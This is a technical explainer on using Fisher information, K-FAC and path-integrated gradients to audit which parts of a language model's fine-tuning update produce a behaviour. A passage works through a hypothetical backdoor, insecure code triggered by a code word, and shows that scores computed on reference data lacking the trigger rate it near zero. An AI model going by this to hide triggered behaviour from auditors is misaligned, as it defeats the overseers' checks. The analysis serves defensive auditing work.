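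Adding a multiple of u_i v_jᵀ to W shifts the output along u_i whenever the input contains the pattern v_j. The eigenvalue μ_j measures how strongly that pattern appears in the reference data, and λ_i measures how much the model's predictions respond to the shift. A direction can have low sensitivity because the output shift barely affects the predictions or because the input pattern rarely occurs in the reference data. The second possibility should worry an auditor looking for behaviour that appears only on unusual prompts.

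The scores of K-FAC's directions don't depend on how the layer's internal coordinates are oriented, unlike a ranking of individual weights. If we rotate the incoming activations and rotate W to compensate, the eigenvectors v_j rotate too, and the score of each direction stays the same.

The independence assumption is false in general. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, point out that K-FAC does not capture any tendency of large activations and large gradients to occur on the same examples. Suppose the squared component of the activations along v_j and the squared component of the gradients along u_i are each 100 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, so that μ_j = λ_i = 1. K-FAC then gives a sensitivity of λ_i μ_j = 1, but the true sensitivity is 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100 if both are large on the same tokens, and zero if they are never large together.

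EK-FAC corrects this error by keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors but replacing λ_i μ_j with the average of the actual product. To measure that average, it expresses each example's gradient in the curvature basis, squares the coordinates, and averages them over the examples. In the example above, it would correctly give 100 or zero. Hong and colleagues found that in small digit classifiers, wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of K-FAC's error, including its effect on tracing predictions back to training data.

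EK-FAC does not correct K-FAC's directions. Suppose a layer receives a = (2x, y), where x and y are each +1 or −1 at random, and the gradient g is equally likely to be a or −a. Both G and A then have eigenvalues 4 and 1, and K-FAC and EK-FAC both assign sensitivities of 16 and 1 to the two directions on the diagonal. Both methods therefore give an update with coefficients 0.1 and 0.4 along these directions a score of ½ × (16 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.16) = 0.16, and they give the same score to an update with coefficients 0.1 and −0.4. The exact values are 0.32 and zero, because the two changes reinforce each other in the first update and cancel in the second.

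Both methods also omit every Fisher entry that links different layers. Hong and colleagues explain that these entries are large when two layers move the model's outputs in similar ways. They cite theoretical work showing that in very simple networks, before training, the entries become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have many thousands of possible output tokens, but the result doesn't cover trained networks with dozens of layers. In those networks, the sum of the layers' scores could be too low, as the diagonal estimate could.

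K-FAC still represents many interactions within a layer. Ritter, Botev and Barber compared two penalties, and the Kronecker-factored one was more successful.

### Reading an update in the curvature basis

To score an update, an auditor computes G and A on the base model, finds their eigenvectors, and puts these into the columns of two matrices, U_G and U_A. Rotating the update into the curvature basis gives

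C = U_Gᵀ ΔW U_A

The entry C_ij = u_iᵀ ΔW v_j is the amount of the update that lies along the direction u_i v_jᵀ. The directions are perpendicular and have unit length, so the squares of all the entries add up to the squared norm of ΔW. Under the K-FAC approximation, the layer's Fisher-weighted change is

½ Σ λ_i μ_j C_ij²

Each direction's score, again without the factor of ½, is λ_i μ_j C_ij². With EK-FAC, the corrected eigenvalue takes the place of λ_i μ_j.

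Suppose G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, A has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and C is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 3.

| | Direction u₁v₁ᵀ | Direction u₂v₂ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, λμ | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Coefficient, C | 0.1 | 3 |
| Share of squared norm | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Score, λμC² | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Contribution to KL | 0.05 nats | 0.0045 nats |
| Share of score | 92% | 8% |

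About 0.1% of the update's squared norm accounts for about 92% of the score. An auditor who looked only at the update's largest component would have studied the second direction and missed most of the change in the outputs.

Each direction combines an output eigenvector with an input eigenvector, and its sensitivity depends on both. If the coefficient of 3 belonged to u₁v₂ᵀ instead of u₂v₂ᵀ, the sensitivity would be 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and it would contribute 0.45 nats, nine times as much as u₁v₁ᵀ.

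C has as many entries as ΔW, so changing the basis doesn't by itself shorten the list of candidates. The change helps if a few directions account for most of the score, as in the example. A direction is also easier to investigate than a weight. The auditor can look up which passages in the reference data have a large component along v_j, and can graft C_ij u_i v_jᵀ alone into the base model to see its effect.

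### Memorised text and low-curvature directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature basis to separate memorised text from more general abilities. They chose the OLMo-2 language models because the training data are public. For each feed-forward matrix, they computed G and A from about 20 million tokens of training text, with outputs sampled from the model.

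They first compared the activations that memorised and ordinary passages produce. At layer 22 of the 7-billion-weight model, activations were 23.1% stronger for memorised passages along the bottom half of the directions and 26% stronger for ordinary passages along the top tenth.

To test whether the low-curvature directions matter for recitation, Merullo and colleagues removed them. They computed C = U_Gᵀ W U_A, using the pretrained weights W where an auditor would use ΔW. They ranked the directions by λ_i μ_j, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60% of the total λ_i μ_j, and set the remaining coefficients to zero. They did this in layers 23 to 25 of the 7-billion-weight model, to the two input matrices of each feed-forward layer.

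They compared the edit with two alternatives. Balanced Subnet is a supervised method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into rank-one directions and removes the smallest, using only the weights. In the main test, the model saw 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly. A second test asked for the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. None of the methods had been trained or tuned on these quotations. The table gives the share of passages that each model recited exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better).

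| Model and edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, Balanced Subnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

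The supervised method suppressed passages like those in its training examples but left most of the quotations intact. On many memorised prompts, it also made the model repeat the word "measure" over and over. The K-FAC edit generalised much better to the quotations, which suggests that many memorised texts depend on low-curvature directions. However, it raised perplexity by about a fifth in the larger model.

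In the 7-billion-weight model, SVD did almost as well as K-FAC without any gradients or reference data, so this result alone gives little reason to credit curvature. K-FAC had a clearer lead on quotations in the smaller model. It also did better in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on 10% of the images. Each edit cut the share of false labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but K-FAC restored the true label for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9% for SVD. They suggest that a matrix's largest singular directions may roughly coincide with the most common input patterns, which would explain why SVD works, but they did not test this directly. An auditor could apply SVD to ΔW as a low-compute baseline and check whether weighting by curvature changes which directions come first, as it does in the worked example, where the order reverses.

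Merullo and colleagues present the edit as needing no examples of memorised text, but they used such examples to choose which layers to edit. They tried various layers, alone and in combinations of up to three, with several thresholds between 60% and 90%, and checked each choice against known memorised passages. They used curvature to select directions within a layer. The best SVD edit was in layer 21, which is not where the K-FAC edit worked best. An auditor would probably also need a measure of the behaviour in question to choose the layers.

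The edit affected some skills far more than others. As a share of the unedited model's score, performance was:

| Kind of task | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On one problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy at evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely fell, while accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

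These side effects matter when attributing a behaviour to a set of directions. Removing the low-curvature directions stopped most recitation, but it also hurt the model's arithmetic and recall of rare facts. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model has memorised its arithmetic or has a precise mechanism for it that few texts use, because either could explain the result.

Merullo and colleagues reconcile these findings with earlier research that associated memorisation with high curvature. Disturbing the weights that store a memorised passage sharply raises the loss on that passage. They explain that these steep directions differ from passage to passage, whereas directions that implement shared skills matter for many passages at once. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the others. Averaged over all the passages,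 each of these directions has a curvature of 0.1. A shared direction with a curvature of only 1 on every passage has an average of 1, so it ranks above all of them.

Averaging over examples dilutes the idiosyncratic directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling, but Fisher contributions can't cancel because they are never negative. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in small networks using exact Fisher blocks. They also estimate that averaging shrinks such directions in proportion to the number of examples.

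### From pretrained weights to updates

Merullo and colleagues decomposed pretrained weights and ranked the directions without regard to how much of W lay along each. Replacing W with ΔW and multiplying by C_ij² extends their method in a way they did not test. If their explanation also holds for fine-tuning, training that teaches a model something relevant to only a few inputs may put much of the update into directions with low curvature on general text, but the Fisher-weighted score would rank those directions near the bottom.

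Experiments with constrained fine-tuning show that low-curvature directions can hold a large change in ability. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, computed K-FAC matrices from 256 samples of web text and confined the update to directions built from the low-curvature eigenvectors of both G and A. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from zero to 36.9%, the same as with unconstrained fine-tuning. Its average score on general-knowledge tests fell from 24.2% to 22.9%, whereas unconstrained fine-tuning lowered it to 18.1%. A direction that scores low on general text may therefore contribute a great deal to the new behaviour. The result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning puts new skills in such directions, because the method forced the update into them.

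Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which directions were used, or only how many. They made a model forget facts about fictitious authors, using low-curvature, high-curvature or random subspaces of equal dimension. The low-curvature subspace gave stronger forgetting and kept the model's other abilities at every learning rate tried, while the other two damaged those abilities at the highest rate. This is better evidence for ordering directions by curvature than the near-tie with SVD, though it concerns how to train an update, not how to interpret one.

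In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use the basis in a similar way. They rotate each training gradient into the curvature basis, set its high-curvature entries to zero and rotate it back. They taught LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 new facts, and the edited model answered 80.5% of questions about them correctly, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 50.0%. In a small image classifier, where they could also compute the exact Gauss–Newton matrix, K-FAC and EK-FAC gave reasonably similar trade-offs between old and new tasks.

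These methods need much less data than the 20 million tokens that Merullo and colleagues used. Ikram and colleagues preserved the model's abilities well with only 100 samples. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, which applies a K-FAC penalty while fine-tuning an image model, reports that 250 to 300 examples are enough for a reliable estimate. But avoiding the most sensitive directions is a coarser task than ranking all of them, and Merullo and colleagues warn that estimates of the lowest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable.

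None of these experiments searched a finished update for the source of a behaviour. But Xiao and colleagues did compute the K-FAC value of ½ Σ λ_i μ_j C_ij² for nine finished updates, and they measured the actual KL divergence on text where the model's predictions were supposed to stay the same. The updates came from the forgetting task, with three learning rates and three limits on curvature. The two measures ranked eight of the nine updates in the same order, and the K-FAC ranking placed the ninth two places too low.

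The K-FAC estimates were too small by factors of between about 800,000 and 25 million. They ranged from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 9 × 10⁻⁸, while the measured divergences ranged from 0.013 to 0.074 nats. Multiplying all the estimates by one constant would not fix this, because the largest measured divergence was about six times the smallest, while the largest K-FAC value was about 180 times the smallest.

This was a hard test for K-FAC because the updates were designed to avoid high-curvature directions. The score therefore depended on small eigenvalues, where approximation errors matter most. The updates may also have been too large for any local formula. Gradient scaling is another possible source of error. For example, if a program divides the loss by 1,000 tokens before computing gradients, every entry of G is a million times too small. An auditor could separate these causes by computing ½ΔθᵀFΔθ with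 Fisher-vector products. If the result matched the measured divergence, the error would be in the K-FAC estimate, and if it matched the K-FAC estimate, the update would be too large for the quadratic formula.

The same calculation can correct the scale of K-FAC scores. *Beyond the Matrix Sign* (2026), a paper on training methods, computes the K-FAC and Gauss–Newton curvatures along an update direction and multiplies each layer's K-FAC matrix by their ratio. An auditor who did this with ΔW as the direction would get the right Fisher-weighted change for each layer and could compare layers fairly. The correction would not change the ranking of directions within a layer, so any errors in that ranking would remain.

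## How far does the answer depend on the data, the checkpoint and the size of the change?

Even an exact Fisher matrix depends on which inputs we average over and which checkpoint we use. The Fisher-weighted change also relies on the update being small. Two auditors who make different choices can therefore rank the parts of the same update differently, even if both calculate correctly.

### Changing the reference data

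Bernstein and colleagues tested how much the data matter in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, so errors in K-FAC cannot explain their results. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 photographs in two ways that forced it to memorise. In one, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, 1% of the training set. In the other, they replaced 10% of the labels with wrong ones. In both cases the network learned to reproduce every training label. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights along the most sensitive directions and checked what the network could still do.

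With about 45 directions in the first layer, the network reached nearly full accuracy on the photographs but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained to give them (chance would be 10%). In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as the number of directions increased, so no cut-off separated the two. The researchers suggest that by this point the network represents both kinds of image in the same way.

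When some training labels were wrong, the result also depended on which images were used to compute the Fisher matrix. For one convolutional layer near the output, the top directions computed from correctly labelled images restored ordinary accuracy before they restored the wrong labels, and the network often gave mislabelled images their true labels instead. This separation was weaker when the matrix was computed from a sample of the full training set, which included the mislabelled images. When the procedure was applied to all layers at once, the separation was clear with the correctly labelled images but broke down with the sample of the full training set.

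The true Fisher matrix uses outputs drawn from the model, so the wrong labels don't enter the calculation. Adding the mislabelled images still matters, because the model's output on them depends on what it memorised. Noise images contributed mainly to the least sensitive directions, but mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in a constant ratio across the whole ranking.

The effect also depended on the layer in a small three-block transformer trained to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. Keeping only the sensitive directions in the second block's feed-forward layer improved the model's performance on new problems, but doing so elsewhere made it worse.

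Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may change qualitatively in larger models. They also decomposed weights that a network had learned from scratch, not a fine-tuning update. If updates behave similarly, adding examples of the fine-tuned behaviour to the reference data would raise the ranking of the directions that produce it, by different amounts in different layers.

### Behaviour that no reference input elicits

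For a direction v of unit length, the sensitivity is

vᵀFv = E[ (vᵀ∇log p(y | x, θ))² ]

Every term in this average is a square, so the sensitivity is zero exactly when a small step along v changes none of the output probabilities on the reference data.

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain code word, and one direction in the update affects the outputs only when the code word is present. If no reference input contains the code word, the direction scores zero, however far the weights moved along it. Adding more text without the code word or replacing K-FAC with the exact Fisher matrix would not change the score. If the code word occurs in one text in a million, a random sample of 10,000 texts has about a 1% chance of containing it.

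The same direction could rank first if the auditor used the right prompt. Bernstein and colleagues computed Fisher matrices from single images and removed the most sensitive directions from the network. Removing nine directions found from a noise image reduced accuracy across the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. These directions were easy to find when the reference data was an input that depended on them.

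In a real model, the weights behind a hidden behaviour probably affect other outputs slightly, so their score would be small instead of exactly zero. That small score does little to help find them, because thousands of harmless directions also have small scores. If part of an update is large but has a score near zero, it may have no effect on behaviour, or it may act only on prompts missing from the reference data. The Fisher matrix can't distinguish these cases, so a low score on ordinary text is not evidence that a part of the update is safe.

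### Are specialised behaviours in sensitive or insensitive directions?

The choice of data may also explain why two findings seem to conflict. Merullo and colleagues found that memorised text and rare facts depend on low-sensitivity directions, while Springer and colleagues place safety behaviour in high-sensitivity ones, even though refusing harmful requests is also a specialised behaviour. Springer and colleagues define sensitivity on prompts chosen for the safety skill, whereas Merullo and colleagues computed it on broad training text.

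Suppose direction R affects only refusals, with a sensitivity of 10 on harmful requests and 0 on all other text. Direction G affects grammar and has a sensitivity of 1 on every text.

| Reference data | Direction R | Direction G |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 10 | 1 |
| Broad text, 0.1% harmful requests | 0.01 | 1 |

R is ten times as sensitive as G on the first dataset but a hundredth as sensitive on the second, so both teams could be right about the same direction.

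The example shows only that the two claims are compatible. Refusals may differ from memorised passages, because a model might refuse thousands of requests through one mechanism, while each passage may need its own directions. A shared refusal mechanism could then rank fairly high even on broad text. Testing this would require computing the same model's Fisher matrices on harmful requests and on broad text, then checking where the most sensitive directions from the first rank in the second.

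Part of the claim about safety is also true by definition. Springer and colleagues define a skill's sensitive subspace as the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for that skill, so the subspace is highly sensitive on that skill's prompts whatever the skill is. Only measurement can show how few directions account for most of the sensitivity.

### When the change is too large for the formula

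The Fisher matrix also changes with the weights. In the earlier example, the model's single weight is the logit of one token relative to another. The weight starts at zero, where both tokens have a probability of 50%, and fine-tuning raises it. We can calculate the Fisher-weighted change using the Fisher value of either the base or the fine-tuned model, and compare each result with the exact KL divergence from the base to the fine-tuned model.

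| Final logit | Probability of first token | Estimate from base Fisher | Estimate from fine-tuned Fisher | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.125 nats | 0.098 nats | 0.120 nats |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.50 nats | 0.21 nats | 0.43 nats |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.0 nats | 0.14 nats | 1.33 nats |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8.0 nats | 0.011 nats | 3.31 nats |

At a logit of 4, the base Fisher value is 0.25, which gives ½ × 0.25 × 4² = 2.0 nats. The fine-tuned value is 0.982 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0177, which gives 0.14 nats. The base estimate is about 50% too high, and the fine-tuned estimate is too low by a factor of nine. The fine-tuned estimate falls as the change gets larger, because the model's output probability gets so close to 1 that small further changes in the logit barely affect it.

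The KL divergence now also depends on the order of the models. It is 0.60 nats from the fine-tuned model to the base and 1.33 nats from the base to the fine-tuned model.

The base model's Fisher value can also greatly underestimate the change when fine-tuning introduces a behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Suppose the logit for some harmful response starts at −8, a probability of 0.03%, and ends at zero, a probability of 50%. The base Fisher value predicts a divergence of 0.011 nats, but the exact divergence from base to fine-tuned model is 0.69 nats, about 64 times as much. An auditor can therefore miss a new behaviour even with the right prompts, if the base model's probabilities on those prompts are too close to 0 or 1.

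These errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose the change in weight P moves one logit from 0 to 4, and the change in weight Q moves a different logit, used on equally common prompts, from 4 to 0. P's score is 14 times Q's with the base model's Fisher matrix, but one-fourteenth of Q's with the fine-tuned model's. P changed the outputs about 2.2 times as much as Q, measured by the exact divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned model.

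If the scores computed with the original and fine-tuned models differ greatly, the quadratic formula has failed, but similar scores don't show that it works. For example, if a logit goes from −4 to 4, both models give the same Fisher value, 0.0177, and the same estimate, 0.57 nats. The exact divergence is 3.86 nats, because the output probabilities are much more sensitive to the logit midway, where both outcomes are equally likely. Fine-tuning that raises the refusal rate from 2% to 98% could produce this kind of error.

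### How the Fisher matrix moves during fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, Fisher values can shift much more in some layers than in others. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, tracked approximate Fisher values while training image models. For each layer, they made a histogram of the logarithms of the Fisher values and measured how far it had shifted since the previous measurement. When they trained SAM2-Tiny, a model that outlines objects in images, to find cracks in surfaces, the average shift was 11 times as large in the layers that changed most as in the nearly stationary ones. The gap appeared after about 5,000 training steps and persisted.

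In DINOv2, another image model, the average size of the Fisher values changed by only 0.10% to 0.17% between measurements taken five steps apart. Rostami and colleagues report that the shift in the histograms was 41 to 72 times larger, but this ratio is hard to interpret because it compares a distance between distributions with a percentage change. If all the changes in average size had gone in the same direction, they would have added up to roughly 13% to 22% over each 600-step run.

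An auditor can't use these measurements to determine how much the ranking of weights changed. The histogram records how many weights have each Fisher value, but not which ones. If two weights had Fisher values of 4 and 0.01 and then swapped them, the histogram would stay the same while their ranking reversed. Rostami and colleagues prove this limitation. They also compared successive checkpoints instead of the first and last, so a layer could keep showing change and still end up where it started.

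The drift did help with their own goal, choosing which weights to keep training. They froze groups of weights whose histograms had stopped shifting and averaged 82.7% accuracy on eight image tasks, compared with 76.0% when they chose groups by the size of the Fisher values. Changes in the Fisher matrix thus seem to contain information that its size at a single moment does not, at least for deciding what to train.

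In language models, evidence that important components change during fine-tuning comes from circuit discovery rather than Fisher scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Navigating by Old Maps*. Circuit discovery disrupts the connections between a model's components and keeps those whose disruption most affects performance on a task. The connections it keeps form the task's circuit. In this study, the components were individual weight matrices, such as those in one attention head.

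Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and repeatedly extracted their circuits during fine-tuning. The circuits changed substantially, usually more in attention components than in feed-forward ones. They changed even when the researchers used only examples that the base model already answered correctly. Circuits generally changed more for tasks on which the model started below 40% accuracy.

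Chen and colleagues then tested whether they could use a circuit from the base model to choose which components to train. They fine-tuned only the 800 components in the circuit, and compared this with training 800 components chosen at random in the same proportions of attention and feed-forward matrices. Both worked better than training the whole model while also trying to preserve an unrelated skill, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random choice. For an arithmetic task, they got clearly better results when they ran ordinary fine-tuning first, extracted the circuit afterwards, and used it to choose which components of the original model to train.

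They argue that earlier studies reported more success because those studies dealt with factual knowledge, whose circuits lie mostly in the more stable feed-forward layers. Their evidence is rather weak. When they made a model forget hazardous biological knowledge, the base circuit gave a forgetting score of 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random components. For forgetting how to continue repeated patterns, a skill that depends more on attention, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%.

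An auditor already has the fine-tuned model, so they don't need to predict where fine-tuning will act. But if Fisher scores change during fine-tuning as circuits do, scores computed only on the base model could miss components that produce the behaviour afterwards. An auditor could check whether the scores change for a particular pair of models by computing the rankings on both and comparing them.

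### Integrating the gradient between the two models

Recomputing the Fisher matrix at many points between the two models and adding up the Fisher-weighted changes of the small steps doesn't correct for a changing Fisher matrix. The score for each step grows with the square of the step, so the total shrinks as the steps get smaller. If we divide the move from a logit of 0 to 4 into 100 equal steps, the scores add up to about 0.01 nats, although the exact divergence is 1.33 nats. With 1,000 steps, they add up to about 0.001 nats.

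The sum leaves out how successive steps reinforce each other. Rostami and colleagues show that, with the Fisher matrix held fixed, the score of a whole update can be up to T times the sum of the scores of its T steps. In their DINOv2 runs, successive updates pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.89 (1 would mean identical directions).

Gradients do not have this problem, because a first-order change grows in proportion to the step. Let L be any smooth measure of behaviour, and let α run from 0 at the base model to 1 at the fine-tuned model. By the chain rule, L changes at a rate of Σ Δθ_i ∂L/∂θ_i as α increases. Integrating this rate gives

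L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) = Σ Δθ_i ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂θ_i (θ + αΔθ) dα

Each term in the sum is one weight's contribution, which is the distance the weight moved multiplied by its average gradient along the way. The contributions add up exactly to the change in L, however large the update. Integrated Gradients uses the same idea to attribute a model's prediction to parts of its input.

In the logit example, the loss when the first token is correct falls from 0.693 to 0.018 nats, a change of −0.675. The gradient at the base model predicts a change of −2.0, which is impossible because this loss can't fall below zero. That gradient is −0.5. The gradient at the fine-tuned model predicts a change of only −0.07. Averaging the gradient at five evenly spaced logits (0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6) gives a prediction of −0.669, within 1% of the exact value.

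An auditor could set L to the average log-probability of refusing a set of harmful requests. Unlike a Fisher score, each weight's contribution would then be specific to refusals and have a sign. L could also be the KL divergence from the base model, which would give an exact total instead of the quadratic estimate. The calculation needs ordinary gradients at several intermediate models but no Fisher matrix. It still depends on the prompts, so it cannot reveal a behaviour that none of them elicits.

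The method also works with directions. If M is the average gradient for one weight matrix, the contribution of the direction u_i v_jᵀ is C_ij times u_iᵀMv_j, where C_ij is the amount of the update along that direction. An auditor could therefore use K-FAC to choose the directions and the integral to score them.

However, each weight's contribution depends on the path between the two models. Suppose L = ab and fine-tuning moves both a and b from 0 to 1, so that L increases by 1 whichever path is taken. Along the straight line, each weight contributes ½. If a moves first, L stays at 0 until b starts to move, so a contributes 0 and b contributes 1. If b moves first, the contributions are reversed.

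An auditor who has only the two models would normally use the straight line between them, which treats the weights alike but may pass through models that training never produced. If those models behave strangely, the average gradient will partly reflect their behaviour. Saved checkpoints would let the auditor follow the training run more closely. Even then, the contributions do not predict the result of a graft. In the example, copying only the change in a into the base model leaves L at zero, although the straight line assigns that change half the credit.

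Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, used path integrals to study how small language models forget one classification task while learning another. They divided the change in loss between parts of the training algorithm, Adam, rather than between weights. Adam combines the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones, so they split each update into these two parts and integrated along the straight line between the model before and after the update.

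In one supporting experiment, the slope at the starting point predicted that an update would reduce the loss on the old task by 0.130 nats, but the loss rose by 0.288 nats. The integral attributed an increase of 0.310 nats to the earlier gradients and a decrease of 0.022 nats to the current one, which add up to the measured change.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon over single updates. In a uniform sample from two model families, Ruscio and colleagues found 19 increases of more than 0.05 nats that passed their numerical checks. In 17 of them, the initial slope accounted for at least as much of the change as everything else. In the other two, curvature amplified the increase.

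The errors can still accumulate. The researchers also tracked the loss caused by probability moving from the old task's answers to other words. In one run of 128 updates, the sum of the initial slopes predicted that this loss would fall by 0.464 nats, but it rose by 0.136 nats. A whole fine-tuning run often contains many more updates, so the gradient at the base model alone is an even less reliable guide.

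The experiment did not test applying the integral to a whole update and dividing the result among weights or directions. The mathematics is the same, but the gradient may vary much more over the longer distance, so the integral may need more intermediate points. Even for single updates, 48 of the 252 paths in the two model families failed at least one numerical check. An auditor can detect some of these failures by adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the change in L measured directly from the two models.

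## What does the natural gradient reveal about a fine-tuning update?

The gradient of a behaviour has a sign, unlike the Fisher-weighted change, but it leaves out everything else that changed. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998 as a training method, combines the two kinds of information by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. Of all the small steps that improve an objective by the same amount, a step in this direction changes the model's outputs the least. An auditor could use it to estimate how much more fine-tuning changed the outputs than the improvement required.

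### The cheapest step

Let g be the gradient of an objective, for example the average log-probability of refusing a set of harmful requests. A small step δ raises the objective by about gᵀδ and costs ½δᵀFδ nats of KL divergence. We want the lowest cost for a fixed gain c. At the minimum, no small adjustment that keeps the gain at c can lower the cost. This requires the gradient of the cost, Fδ, to be a multiple of g:

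Fδ = kg, so δ = kF⁻¹g

Setting gᵀδ = c gives k = c / (gᵀF⁻¹g). The natural step and its cost are then

δ* = c F⁻¹g / (gᵀF⁻¹g)

minimum cost = c² / (2gᵀF⁻¹g)

Martens describes the natural gradient as the direction of steepest descent when KL divergence measures distance. The ordinary gradient is the steepest direction only if distance means the length of the step in weight space.

Suppose a model has two weights, with Fisher matrix F = diag(4, 1) and gradient g = (2, 1), and we want to raise the objective by 0.1. Then F⁻¹g = (0.5, 1) and gᵀF⁻¹g = 2, so the smallest KL divergence that achieves this is 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025 nats. The table compares the natural step with an ordinary gradient step and an invented fine-tuning update, all of which achieve the same gain.

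| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 nats |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0034 nats |
| Invented update | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.125 nats |

The ordinary gradient moves weight 1 further because it has more effect on the objective, even though the outputs are four times as sensitive to weight 1 as to weight 2. For the same improvement in the objective, the ordinary step therefore changes the outputs 36% more than the natural step does. The difference can be much larger in a real model. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, proves that if all sensitivities lie between m and M, the ordinary step changes the outputs at most (M + m)² / (4Mm) times as much as the natural one. This limit is about 1.56 in the example, but about 250,000 if the largest sensitivity is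 a million times the smallest.

### How much of an update was necessary?

We can write any update with gain c as the natural step plus a remainder, Δθ = δ* + e. Both Δθ and δ* have the same gain, so gᵀe = 0. Since Fδ* is a multiple of g, the cross term eᵀFδ* is also zero, and the costs add up:

½ΔθᵀFΔθ = c² / (2gᵀF⁻¹g) + ½eᵀFe

The second term is the excess, the output change that the gain did not require. For the invented update, the remainder is (0.175, −0.35) and the excess is 0.1225 nats, or 98% of the total. If a developer claimed that fine-tuning had only made a model refuse harmful requests more often, an excess this large would be reason to look for other changes.

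No published study seems to have applied this calculation to a finished fine-tuning update. Picozzi derives the identity for interventions on a model's activations, and also measured a closely related quantity in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using a matrix for the final layer in place of F. Over 80 examples, a natural-gradient step on the training loss had an average squared alignment of 0.68 with the smallest step, measured by that matrix, that would change a chosen behaviour by the same amount. Squared alignment equals the share of the training step's squared length that this change needs, so about a third was excess. These were single idealised training steps, and the share could be very different for a whole fine-tuning run.

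Excess can come from new wording in the refusals as well as from unrelated behaviour. It also depends on the reference data. With F = diag(4, 0), moving weight 2 by 0.1 would achieve the whole gain with no measured change in the model's outputs, so the formula would count all the measured change from any update as excess. This could happen if only weight 2 affected refusals on prompts missing from the reference data. The reference data should therefore include the prompts used to measure the behaviour.

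The natural step also doesn't reliably show which weights produced the gain. It moves weight 2 by +0.05, but the invented update moved that weight by −0.3, which lowered the objective. For a small update, each weight's contribution is its movement multiplied by its gradient, which gives +0.4 for weight 1 and −0.3 for weight 2.

All these formulas fail for large updates, as the logit examples showed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K, and most training settings produced a per-token KL divergence of up to 0.3. For a change that large, an auditor would need to compare the quadratic estimate with the measured divergence before interpreting the excess.

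### Is "this weight" a meaningful answer?

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. If a score differs between two such sets, it depends partly on how the model is parameterized, not just on what the model computes.

Suppose we rewrite the weights θ as Tθ, where T is an invertible matrix, without changing the function the model computes. The update becomes TΔθ and, by the chain rule, the Fisher matrix becomes T⁻ᵀFT⁻¹, where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of T⁻¹. The T's cancel in ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, so the Fisher-weighted change stays the same, and so does its minimum. Martens shows that the empirical Fisher transforms in the same way, so invariance is no reason to prefer the true Fisher.

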